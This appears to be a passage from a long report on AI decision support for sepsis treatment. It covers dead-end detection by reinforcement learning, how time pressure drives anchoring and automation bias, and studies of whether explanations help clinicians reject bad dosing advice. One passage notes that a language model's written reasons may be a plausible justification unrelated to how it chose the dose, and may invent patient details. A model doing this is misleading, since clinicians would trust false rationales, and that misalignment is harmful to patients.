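The 30% in this example depends on the care those patients happened to get later. Dead-end Discovery instead assumes that at every later step the patient gets the treatment least likely to end in death. For a patient in state s who receives treatment a, the value is:

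Q_D(s, a) = sum over all possible next states of: probability of that state × (reward on reaching it + value of the best treatment there)

The D stands for death. Because the formula assumes the best possible care from then on, −Q_D is the minimum probability of death after the treatment. Fatemi and colleagues proved that it is the sum of three probabilities:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability that the patient dies at the next step. M_D covers patients who avoid both but die later despite the best care.

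### From a probability to a warning

Fatemi and colleagues wanted a policy to choose a treatment less often the more likely it is to lead to a dead-end, a property they call treatment security. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability at least λ, a secure policy chooses it with probability at most 1 − λ. For example, if a treatment leads to either outcome 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

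The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which states are dead-ends, so the program cannot count how often a treatment leads to one. The theorem gets around this with a rule that uses only Q_D:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a in state s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another litre of fluid would put 80% of patients like the man with pneumonia into a dead-end. The other 20% would reach a state in which a quarter of patients die even with the best care. The minimum probability of death is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85, so Q_D is −0.85 and the policy may choose the litre at most 15% of the time. This is stricter than the 20% limit that security requires. If Q_D is exact, the rule is never too lenient, because M_D cannot be negative, so −Q_D is at least P_D + F_D.

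A doctor treating one man either gives him a litre of fluid or doesn't, so the 15% limit can only apply across many patients. The rule is a weak minimum standard for a policy, because it permits the fluid for 15% of such patients even if another treatment would save nearly all of them. In practice, Fatemi and colleagues used the values to decide when to show a flag.

They also trained a second network, the R-network, to confirm the warnings. It receives +1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so its value, Q_R, is the maximum probability of recovery. With perfect estimates, the R-network would be redundant, because the highest chance of recovery is 1 minus the lowest chance of death. Real estimates contain errors, so the program flags a treatment only if both networks give it a poor rating. This protects against a random error in one network but not against misleading records, because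 both networks learn from the same patients.

The researchers first tried the method on Life-Gate, a simple grid game in which they knew where the dead-ends were. The player can see only its own position, and in one region it drifts towards death whatever move it makes. Even before training was complete, the method's estimates separated most of this region from the rest of the grid. However, a program can try every move in a game many times.

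### What the method found in sepsis

Fatemi and colleagues then applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died, from the Boston database used to develop the AI Clinician. They kept that system's four-hour blocks and its 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. One neural network condensed each patient's history into 64 numbers, which served as the state, and two more estimated Q_D and Q_R for every treatment. The test group contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived.

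The program gave a treatment a red flag if Q_D was −0.25 or lower and Q_R was 0.75 or lower. A red flag meant that the estimated risk of death was at least 25% even with the best later care. The thresholds for a yellow flag were −0.15 for Q_D and 0.85 for Q_R. The program also flagged the patient's state when the median values across all 25 treatments met the same thresholds.

This is far from a true dead-end, where the risk is 100%, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading a red flag as proof of one. They also chose the thresholds from graphs of the test patients' values, so the flags may work less well in new patients.

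| Hours before the end of the record | Red-flagged treatments, patients who died | Red-flagged treatments, survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Over nine times as many patients survived as died, so even a 0.6% false-positive rate at 24 hours can account for many of the red flags. If the 24-hour rates applied to the whole test group, the program would flag the treatment of about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived. It would give no red flag at that point for the other 248 who died.

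The results don't establish Fatemi and colleagues' conclusion that about 12% of the treatments given to dying patients reduced their chances of survival. A red flag counts as a false positive only if the patient survived, but patients can survive a harmful treatment or die after the right one, as *medR* (2026) points out about intensive care. The test shows that the program has some ability to identify patients who will die, which is what a descriptive flag needs but is not enough for a treatment warning.

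Flags on patients' states rose at nearly the same rate as flags on treatments. Among patients who died, 10.6% had a red-flagged state 24 hours before death and 22.0% had one four hours before. Many of the treatment flags may therefore have reflected how sick the patient was.

To find out whether treatment mattered, the researchers compared 74 patients who died with 77 survivors, lining up their records at the first flag. The two groups had similar estimates and severity scores before the flag, but afterwards the survivors improved and the others declined. The estimates had begun to fall four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluid and vasopressors, and the networks rated several other treatments as safer than the ones given.

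Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline. But doctors give more drugs when a patient starts to deteriorate, so deterioration could explain both the extra treatment and the deaths. The same confounding affects treatment recommendations. The claim that safer options existed also comes from the networks' own estimates, so it is not independent evidence that those estimates are correct.

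### What the records and estimates leave out

Some of the deaths the program learns from followed a decision to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues treat the last entry in a dying patient's record as the death, even if the patient lived for hours or days afterwards. That entry may mark the moment when staff disconnected a device or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors and family agree to stop vasopressors for a dying woman, her record shows no vasopressor followed by death, and the program may learn that withholding the drug is dangerous. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes admissions in which doctors withdrew treatment. This removes the misleading dose records, but also some of the sickest patients, for whom doctors may most need advice.

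A red flag could also be self-fulfilling. If doctors gave up on a patient because of the flag and the patient died, the record would seem to confirm it. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the system to deny patients treatment.

Assuming perfect later care can hide a danger. Suppose a small dose of vasopressor is fairly safe if somebody checks the man's blood pressure soon afterwards and raises the dose. Of such patients, 10% die with prompt checks and 35% die on a busy night without them. Because −Q_D assumes the prompt checks happen, it is 0.10 and the program shows no flag, although the real risk that night is above the red threshold.

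The dispute over rewarding only survival also applies to learning which treatments to warn against. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) argues that a program rewarded only for the final outcome will exploit whatever shortcuts the data allow, including coincidental patterns from how the data were produced. It recommends intermediate rewards tied to how the disease works. *medR* similarly rewards signs that a patient is stabilizing and keeps survival as a separate check. But intermediate rewards can also mislead. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) found that a program rewarded only for short-term pain relief suggested doses associated with higher mortality. A warning system that ignored deaths could likewise miss dangerous treatments.

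The original study tested Dead-end Discovery only on past records from one hospital and did not ask clinicians to judge its warnings. This is common in the field, which Zhao describes as having many policies but little evidence from real use.

### A more cautious version

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) introduces DistDeD, a version of the method that gives earlier warnings. The original method estimates a treatment's average outcome, whereas DistDeD estimates the whole range of outcomes and averages the worst ones. It draws 1,000 values from the estimated range and, if the user chooses to focus on the worst 10%, averages the lowest 100. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk. In the sepsis tests of early warning, the threshold was −0.5 for the death network and 0.5 for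 the recovery network.

In principle, averaging the worst tenth of outcomes adds no new information. A patient's true outcome is always −1 (death) or 0 (survival). If 5% of patients die, they make up half of the worst tenth, and the average for that tenth is −0.5. With perfect estimates, DistDeD would flag any treatment whose minimum risk of death is at least 5%, and the original method could do the same with a threshold of −0.05.

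But the estimates are far from perfect, and DistDeD's seem to be better. Killian and colleagues also added a penalty that keeps the program from overestimating how well treatments missing from the data would work. They tested both methods on records of 6,188 patients from a newer version of the Boston database. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, DistDeD's flags scored 0.79 at separating patients who died from survivors, and the original's scored 0.66. Adding only the penalty or only the range of outcomes raised the original's score to 0.77.

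Greater caution has a price. The table gives the share of patients who received at least one flag during their stay.

| Method | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Dead-end Discovery | 41% | 11% |
| DistDeD, averaging all outcomes | 58% | 16% |
| DistDeD, worst 50% | 77% | 34% |
| DistDeD, worst 10% | 91% | 70% |

With the worst-10% setting, DistDeD would flag about 150 of the 167 test patients who died, but also about 740 of the 1,070 who survived. Five out of six flagged patients would live. Because most patients would be flagged, a doctor could learn little from a flag about a particular patient.

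These figures describe flags on patients' states, which Killian and colleagues prioritized. The researchers make no causal claims about treatments, so the study does not show that DistDeD gives better treatment warnings. The newer records also come from the same hospital as the older ones.

Other researchers have built safety limits into programs that recommend treatments. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) describes one that learns its limits from patient records. In tests on sepsis data, it recommended no doses that the researchers had defined as too high and no dose changes they had defined as too sudden. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores such programs on effectiveness and on safety over a patient's whole course of treatment. These programs still make prescriptive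 recommendations, so a doctor may never learn which options the limits ruled out.

### Does avoiding bad treatments need less data?

Killian told MIT News that learning which treatments to avoid requires less data than learning which is best. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* likewise argues that finding the best treatment requires a very large dataset, which medicine cannot provide.

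Researchers may have enough data to identify a terrible treatment but not enough to choose between two good ones. Suppose 20% of patients die on the standard treatment. A trial would need about 20 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that another treatment kills 60%, but about 6,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting that a third treatment reduces deaths to 18%.

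However, identifying a harmful treatment takes less data only when the difference in outcomes is large. A treatment that was far better than all the others would be just as easy to identify, and a warning about a slightly harmful dose would need data from thousands of patients. Terrible treatments may also be rare in the records because doctors avoid them. Adding more data of the same kind also doesn't remove confounding.

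Fatemi and colleagues also argue mathematically that avoiding dead-ends is an "exponentially smaller problem" than finding the best treatment. Every state that follows a dead-end is either another dead-end or death, so a program can learn that a dead-end has a value of −1 without learning anything about the other paths a patient might take. To find the best treatment, it would have to value all of those paths.

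The guarantee assumes that the program stores a separate value for every combination of state and treatment, and starts each value at −1. Any treatment absent from the records keeps that value and looks like a dead-end, which the researchers acknowledge may increase false positives. They give no such guarantee for neural networks, which the sepsis program used.

The shortcut works for treatments that certainly lead to a dead-end or death, but the program's threshold for a red flag is only −0.25. To tell −0.25 from −0.20, the program has to estimate how patients would fare under the best later care, which is the same problem that makes recommending treatments hard. Anyone who knew Q_D exactly could recommend the treatment with the highest value.

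Killian and colleagues tested how performance changed with less data. DistDeD scored 0.79 with all 4,641 training patients, 0.70 with three-quarters of them, and 0.68 with a tenth. With a tenth of the patients, the original method fell from 0.66 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Neither study trained a recommending program on the same records for comparison, so neither directly tests the claim that warnings need less data. The claim is plausible for treatments that are both common and much worse than the alternatives, but doubtful for the moderate risks that these programs flag.

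### What warnings alone miss

A system can warn against some failures to treat. Giving neither fluid nor a vasopressor is one of the 25 options in Dead-end Discovery, so the system can flag it like any other. But if the system runs only when a doctor places an order, it will never check a decision to do nothing. Developers would have to make it review each patient's current treatment at regular intervals.

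Even then, it could not warn that a treatment outside its list was missing. The man with pneumonia needs antibiotics, but Dead-end Discovery considers only fluid and vasopressors. If nobody gives him antibiotics, all 25 combinations may start to look dangerous, and none of the flags will identify the missing antibiotics as the reason. Such gaps matter because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests were omissions.

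Warnings are also little help when every option is risky. Suppose the man's minimum risk of death is 40% with one treatment, 50% with another and 70% with a third. All three would get a red flag, but his doctor still has to choose, and the flags would not show that the first treatment could save 30 more patients in every 100 than the third.

The rule for secure policies fails in a similar way. If the only three options carry minimum risks of 80%, 85% and 90%, a policy may choose them at most 20%, 15% and 10% of the time. These limits add up to only 45%, but the policy must always choose one of the three. Fatemi and colleagues accept on their conference poster that it is impossible to secure every policy.

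For patients like this, the software could show the estimated risk of each option side by side. This would rank the options for the doctor, but the order would depend on small differences between treatments, which are the hardest to estimate from records.

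## What does time pressure do to the way people use advice?

Doctors in a hurry make worse decisions even without software. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynaecology handled 73.2% of clinical scenarios correctly with no time limit and 49.6% with one. The timed scenarios were harder, but adjusting for this raised the residents' timed score to only 56.5%. Language models given the same task dropped less, from 76.9% to 67.5%. A rushed doctor therefore has more to gain from good advice, though she has less time to check it for mistakes.

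### How haste changes a decision

A doctor with plenty of time can compare treatments one by one. Mastrianni and colleagues explain that people under pressure are more likely to recognize a situation as similar to a past one, or to apply a rule of thumb. This often works well. A doctor who has treated hundreds of people in septic shock may see at once that the man with pneumonia needs a vasopressor. But shortcuts fail when a case only looks familiar, and researchers have identified thirty ways this happens in emergency medicine. One is confirmation bias, in which a doctor looks for evidence that supports her diagnosis and neglects evidence against it.

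When software makes a recommendation, clinicians can also take the shortcut of staying close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. People start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort, so they stop when they reach a plausible answer, and they stop sooner when they have less time.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe this with a formula. For a choice between two treatments, A and B:

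final odds of A over B = (odds from the patient's data)^α × (odds from the advice)^β × (odds from earlier beliefs)^γ

Someone who weighs everything properly has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring on the advice means that β is greater than 1.

Suppose the man's doctor starts with no preference between fluid and a vasopressor. His signs favour the vasopressor by 3 to 1, and the software's advice, given its record, should count as 2 to 1 for fluid. If she weighs both properly, the odds are 3 × ½, or 1.5 to 1 for the vasopressor. If she is rushed and β rises to 2, the odds for the vasopressor fall to 3 × ¼, or 0.75 to 1, and she gives the fluid.

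The reverse can happen if the clinician has already settled on a treatment. Her first judgement is then the anchor, γ is greater than 1, and even good advice may not change her mind.

Hurried people also check less. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites an experiment in which people with an automated aid searched X-rays less when short of time. Some clinicians check little even without an emergency. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 12 clinicians worked through complex written cases in sessions of about 90 minutes. When they consulted a language model freely, they tended to scan its answer for one confirming detail and move on.

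### Advice before or after a first judgement

Rastogi and colleagues tested anchoring on 47 people recruited online, who predicted whether students would pass a class. They practised on 15 students and were told that the prediction software was 85% accurate. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 more students, with the software's prediction on screen from the start. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

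Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They rejected about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had. The extra time seems to have helped people catch errors they could recognize, without making them more suspicious in general. However, only 58.3% of the predictions in the test were correct, so the claim of 85% accuracy had encouraged people to rely on the software too much.

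In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people solved spatial puzzles or estimated counts on their own, then saw the software's suggestion and gave a final answer. They generally stuck to their first answers, but they followed the suggestions more often when they had longer to consider them. More time therefore made people more likely to follow the software in this experiment, but less likely to in the other. In both, people with less time stayed closer to where they had started.

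Cao and colleagues also shortened the time for the first answer, and the effect depended on the task. An experiment by Hua and colleagues suggests why the time for the first answer matters. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. After a first answer, participants saw the output of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time. Seeing the output improved their accuracy most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds.

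In this experiment, people were rushed while looking at the faces, so they had only a weak first judgement to defend. The faces had also disappeared, so people could not check the verdict against them. In an earlier version with easier faces, the differences were not statistically significant, perhaps because people did well without help.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders directly. Participants followed logical rules to prescribe medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some saw a clock and a suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien, and the others saw no timer.

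| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score per alien (best medicine 1, second-best 0.5)** | | |
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Advice at once | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| **Seconds per alien** | | |
| No advice | 86 | 44 |
| Advice at once | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after a first answer | 79 | 55 |
| **Share of wrong or second-best advice followed** | | |
| Advice at once | 41% | 59% |
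| Advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% |

When timed, people who saw the advice immediately followed much more of the poor advice, but they still scored far better than people who got no advice. People who would do badly alone can rely too much on advice and still make better decisions with it.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked with a timer that switched on and off every five minutes. Participants who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. Doctors might carry habits from a busy hour into a quiet one, though nobody in these experiments was a doctor. The participants also knew little that the software didn't, whereas a doctor can see the patient.

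### Clinicians under time pressure

The most direct evidence from medical staff comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts did this first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with a program's estimate on screen. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

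| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the program | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The program reduced errors overall, but the experts relied on it more when a countdown put them under time pressure. If its estimate was 10 points higher, their final estimate was 4.1 points higher on average without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. More experienced experts relied on it less.

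The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one type of genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert who had been on the wrong side moved to the correct one after seeing a correct AI estimate. The 38 harmful changes were split evenly between timed and untimed images, but their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4.

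Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because there were only 19 cases in each group and the errors varied widely. The 7% rate of automation bias is also uncertain, because experts might have changed some of their estimates after two weeks even without the program.

A companion analysis, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports that the experts were about as confident with the countdown (3.63 out of 5) as without it (3.65). They relied more on the program under time pressure with almost no loss of confidence, so a doctor may not be able to tell from her confidence that haste has affected her judgement.

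In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), the first report of the experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues point out that real pathologists feel pressure from a pile of specimens, not a countdown. An emergency differs even more from the experiment, because the patient may get worse while the doctor thinks.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports a newer experiment in which 228 critical care physicians chose fluid and vasopressor treatments for difficult written cases of septic shock. They took a median of 106 seconds per case, but the researchers didn't vary the time available. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of decisions, while those without advice chose it in 8.0%. The increase was similar for good and poor advice, which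 suggests anchoring.

Many physicians used the recommendation as a starting point. They chose a treatment one step away from it in 38.8% of decisions when the advice was poor, compared with 21.3% when it was good. When the advice was poor, an expert panel was much more likely to judge these nearby treatments optimal than treatments further away. One participant wrote that the software "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". With 106 seconds, a doctor can sometimes turn a poor suggestion into a good treatment, but nobody has shown that doctors can do this in 20 seconds.

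### Early advice and late advice

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when the advice would appear, but in an emergency its timing depends on when the data arrive. When the man with pneumonia reaches hospital, the software may have only his age, his medical history and a few blood pressure readings. An hour later it also has his blood test results and his response to the first treatment, but by then his doctor has already chosen that treatment.

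Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100 doctors, 30 would choose the wrong treatment on their own. Early advice reaches all 100 and is right 70% of the time. Late advice is right 85% of the time, but 80 of the doctors have already acted when it arrives. Suppose also that the software is equally accurate whether or not the doctor is right.

| | Early advice | Late advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who can still change their plan | 100 | 20 |
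| Wrong plans that the advice could correct | 21 | 5 |
| Right plans that the advice could spoil | 21 | 2 |

Early advice could do much more good than late advice, but also much more harm, and the balance depends on whether doctors can tell right advice from wrong. Late advice scores better on an accuracy test but changes very little.

Developers often train sepsis programs on past patient records to predict when a patient will meet a standard definition of sepsis, such as Sepsis-3, which requires organ dysfunction as well as infection. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians at three medical centres descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition (95% interval 5.3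 to 8.8 hours).

A program that correctly predicted sepsis three hours ahead would therefore alert these clinicians about four hours after they wanted to start treatment. But all eight patients had sepsis, so the survey doesn't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated just as early. A program could still help by identifying those patients. Weissman and colleagues recommend training such programs to predict outcomes that match the decisions clinicians make.

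A program can also appear to give early warning because it picks up what doctors already suspect. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* describes a 2024 analysis of the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score built into widely used medical records software. The score updates every 20 minutes. Researchers examined the scores already produced for 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. They calculated how often a patient with sepsis had a higher score than a patient without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

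| Scores included | Patient with sepsis scored higher |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection. The researchers think the score relied on signs of this suspicion in the records, including tests and antibiotics. This may not explain the whole drop, since patients are usually less sick early on and harder for any program to identify. Whatever the reason, the score was barely better than chance before doctors had thought of sepsis, when a warning could have changed their minds.

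These results come from one hospital's use of the score, and newer programs may do better. Developers can test this by counting only the predictions that a program makes before doctors act. The same test would suit treatment recommendations, which can look accurate if the software's input includes the right drug because a doctor has already started it.

### Asking for a first judgement

The best-known remedy for anchoring on software's advice is to hide it until the person has given an answer. In the aliens experiment, this lowered the share of poor advice that people followed under time pressure from 59% to 44%. It also added 14 seconds per alien and raised the average score by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. At those speeds, a person could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with immediate advice, but about 22 with delayed advice. That delay is a serious drawback when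 patients are queuing, though it may be well worth accepting for a single decision about a vasopressor.

Showing advice only after a first judgement may not always take longer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing software's findings together with an X-ray and showing them after a first diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that the time people spent did not differ between the two. But people may then anchor on their own first judgement instead of the advice. Such designs also don't always lead people to rely on advice appropriately. Mastrianni and colleagues note that they can make people accept less advice, whether it is right or wrong, and that users find them less useful.

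Software could instead ask for a first judgement only from people who need it. Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants by how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who followed it most scored about 55% with immediate advice and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way, but were faster with immediate advice. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their group for the next ten. This was an exploratory analysis, and the method would be hard to use in a hospital, where clinicians often can't know which advice was wrong.

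Another option is to vary the time by case. Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the software's confidence in its prediction was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. But when people also saw the confidence level, they were better at rejecting wrong predictions made with low confidence. The method depends on the software's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, because people have the least time to catch errors made with high confidence. In an emergency, the patient's condition may also leave no extra time.

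Emergency doctors often have a plan before the software has enough data to advise them. In the paediatric trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, many participants had made an initial decision before the recommendation appeared. A hospital could therefore have the team leader state the plan aloud before anyone looks at the recommendation. Only if the two differ would the team spend a few seconds asking what the software, or the team itself, may have missed. This would add little delay, but it would not catch an error that the doctor and the software share.

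## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

When a doctor and the software disagree, an explanation might help the doctor decide which is right. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes how this should work. A doctor given a bad recommendation reads the explanation, finds a flaw in it or finds nothing about the patient that would justify the advice, and so rejects the advice. This can only work if explanations of bad advice look different from explanations of good advice, and if the doctor has time to see the difference.

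### What five kinds of explanation show

Suppose the software recommends 250 ml of fluid and noradrenaline at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute for the man with pneumonia. The table gives an invented example of each kind of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | What the screen might show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | "Main factors: low blood pressure, heart failure, fluid already given" | Whether these factors justify this dose |
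| Similar past patients | "Of 100 similar patients, 40 got this treatment and 10 of them died" | Whether the treatment affected the deaths |
| Counterfactual | "Without heart failure, the advice would be 500 ml" | Whether either amount is right |
| Supporting evidence | A guideline on when to start a vasopressor | Whether the guideline suits this man |
| Written reasons | "His heart failure makes more fluid risky, so start noradrenaline now" | Whether the software chose the dose for these reasons |

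Feature importance ranks the patient's data by how much each item affected the output. One common method uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a score among the inputs. Suppose a program rates noradrenaline at 20 out of 100 for an average patient, and is then used for a man with low blood pressure and heart failure. The rating is 50 with only his blood pressure as input, 30 with only his heart failure, and 80 with both. Blood pressure adds 30 points if it is entered first and 50 if it is entered second, so its share is the average, 40. Heart failure adds 10 if entered first and 30 if entered second, so its share is 20. The shares add up to the 60-point difference between this man's rating and the average patient's.

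A doctor can use a list of the factors behind a recommendation to check that the software has the right facts. But the list doesn't show whether low blood pressure should count for 40 points, or why the dose is 0.1 and not 0.5. If the list leaves out heart failure, the doctor can't tell whether the software lacks that information or gives it little weight.

Similar past patients are easier to picture, and their records show what happened to them. The records don't show what would have happened on another dose, so confounding is as much a problem here as for the advice itself. Very few of these patients may also have received a given treatment. If only 10 of the 100 most similar patients did, one more death raises the treatment's death rate by ten percentage points.

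A counterfactual explanation shows how the program's output would change if the patient's data (as in the table) or the treatment were different. For example, the program might estimate a 30% risk of death with the recommended dose of fluid and 31% with twice as much. The doctor would see that the two estimates are nearly the same, and she could choose the dose she prefers. However, both estimates come from the same program, so the same mistakes may affect both.

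Supporting evidence comes from outside the program, so the doctor can judge it separately. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) summarize the sepsis guidelines as about 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight, then a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. If the man weighs 70 kg, that is 2.1 litres, and he has had 2 litres. The guidelines therefore support starting noradrenaline about now, but the doctor can't tell from them whether another 250 ml is safe for his heart. A citation also doesn't prove that the program used the guidelines. The AI Clinician, for example, learned its doses from patient records alone.

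A language model can write reasons that draw on all of these and read as easily as a colleague's note. But it writes both its recommendation and its reasons by predicting which words should come next. The reasons may match what led to the dose, or they may be a plausible justification that the model could also have written for a different dose. They can also include made-up details about the patient.

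### Dosing experiments with intensive care staff

In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London tested feature importance on 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 written sepsis cases. Depending on the case, they had no help, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by software, or that dose with a list of the main factors behind it.

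The software's recommended dose clearly influenced what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Compared with unaided prescriptions, fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the advice alone and 85 ml an hour when they also saw the explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount either way. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings didn't predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Several said the listed factors made no physiological sense.

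Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have been too basic, or that the advice alone already had as much influence as it could. The experiment measured how much doses changed and didn't separate good advice from bad, so it can't show whether the explanation improved anyone's judgement.

Sivaraman and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation with 24 intensive care clinicians. They rebuilt the AI Clinician using newer records and picked four patients for whom its advice differed from what most doctors had done. Each clinician treated the first patient without advice and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five most important features. For the fourth, they saw a ranking of five possible treatments, coloured to show how often past doctors had chosen each one.

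The feature chart showed why a patient belonged to one of the AI Clinician's 750 groups, but not why that group should get a particular dose. The researchers had trained a second program to predict a patient's group, and used Shapley values to explain that program. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was a reason to give fluid instead of a vasopressor, and rejected the advice.

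Clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the feature chart than with words alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.1 points higher. But explanations hardly changed their decisions. They chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. Clinicians always saw the explanations in the same order, so familiarity with the software may account for some of the higher ratings.

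Seven of the 24 clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Two always accepted at least part of it, and three either accepted or rejected all of it, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting a vasopressor but changing the amount of fluid, or by agreeing with a treatment but delaying it. A doctor who starts the man's noradrenaline now but holds back the 250 ml has followed only part of the advice, so a simple count of agreement doesn't capture much of what she did with it.

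Clinicians often reacted to the dose rather than the explanation. One described a recommendation of 75 ml over four hours as "like sprinkling water on her". That clinician may well have been right, but the researchers could not score any of these decisions because nobody knows the best dose for these patients.

### When the advice is wrong

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch dangerous dose recommendations. They put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor prescribed fluid and noradrenaline, saw a dose that supposedly came from an AI system, and could then revise the prescription. The researchers chose a safe dose for four patients and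 a dangerously high or low one for two.

Four explanations appeared beside each dose: the main features, three influential past patients, the predicted change in the risk of death, and how much better the software rated this dose than the alternatives.

The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The odds of letting a dose through were about 12 times higher if it was safe, so these doctors could clearly tell the two apart. They would still have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses, though they asked for a senior opinion in roughly half of those cases.

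The doctors also wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The screen with the advice drew an average of 962 fixations when the dose was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Each explanation drew an average of 94 when the dose was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could easily be chance with so few doctors. The doctors didn't look back at the monitor or the chart more often after an unsafe dose. They may simply have compared the dose with the one they had just prescribed.

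The explanations had little chance to help. For each patient, the researchers showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe doses, so their content could not help doctors tell the two apart. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and the doctors were in no hurry, taking more than five minutes per patient. Subtler errors or better explanations might have produced a different result.

An earlier experiment compared several explanations of right and wrong advice, though not for an urgent decision. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for written cases. Experts had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Every clinician saw five cases without advice, eight with a correct top recommendation and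 four with a wrong one.

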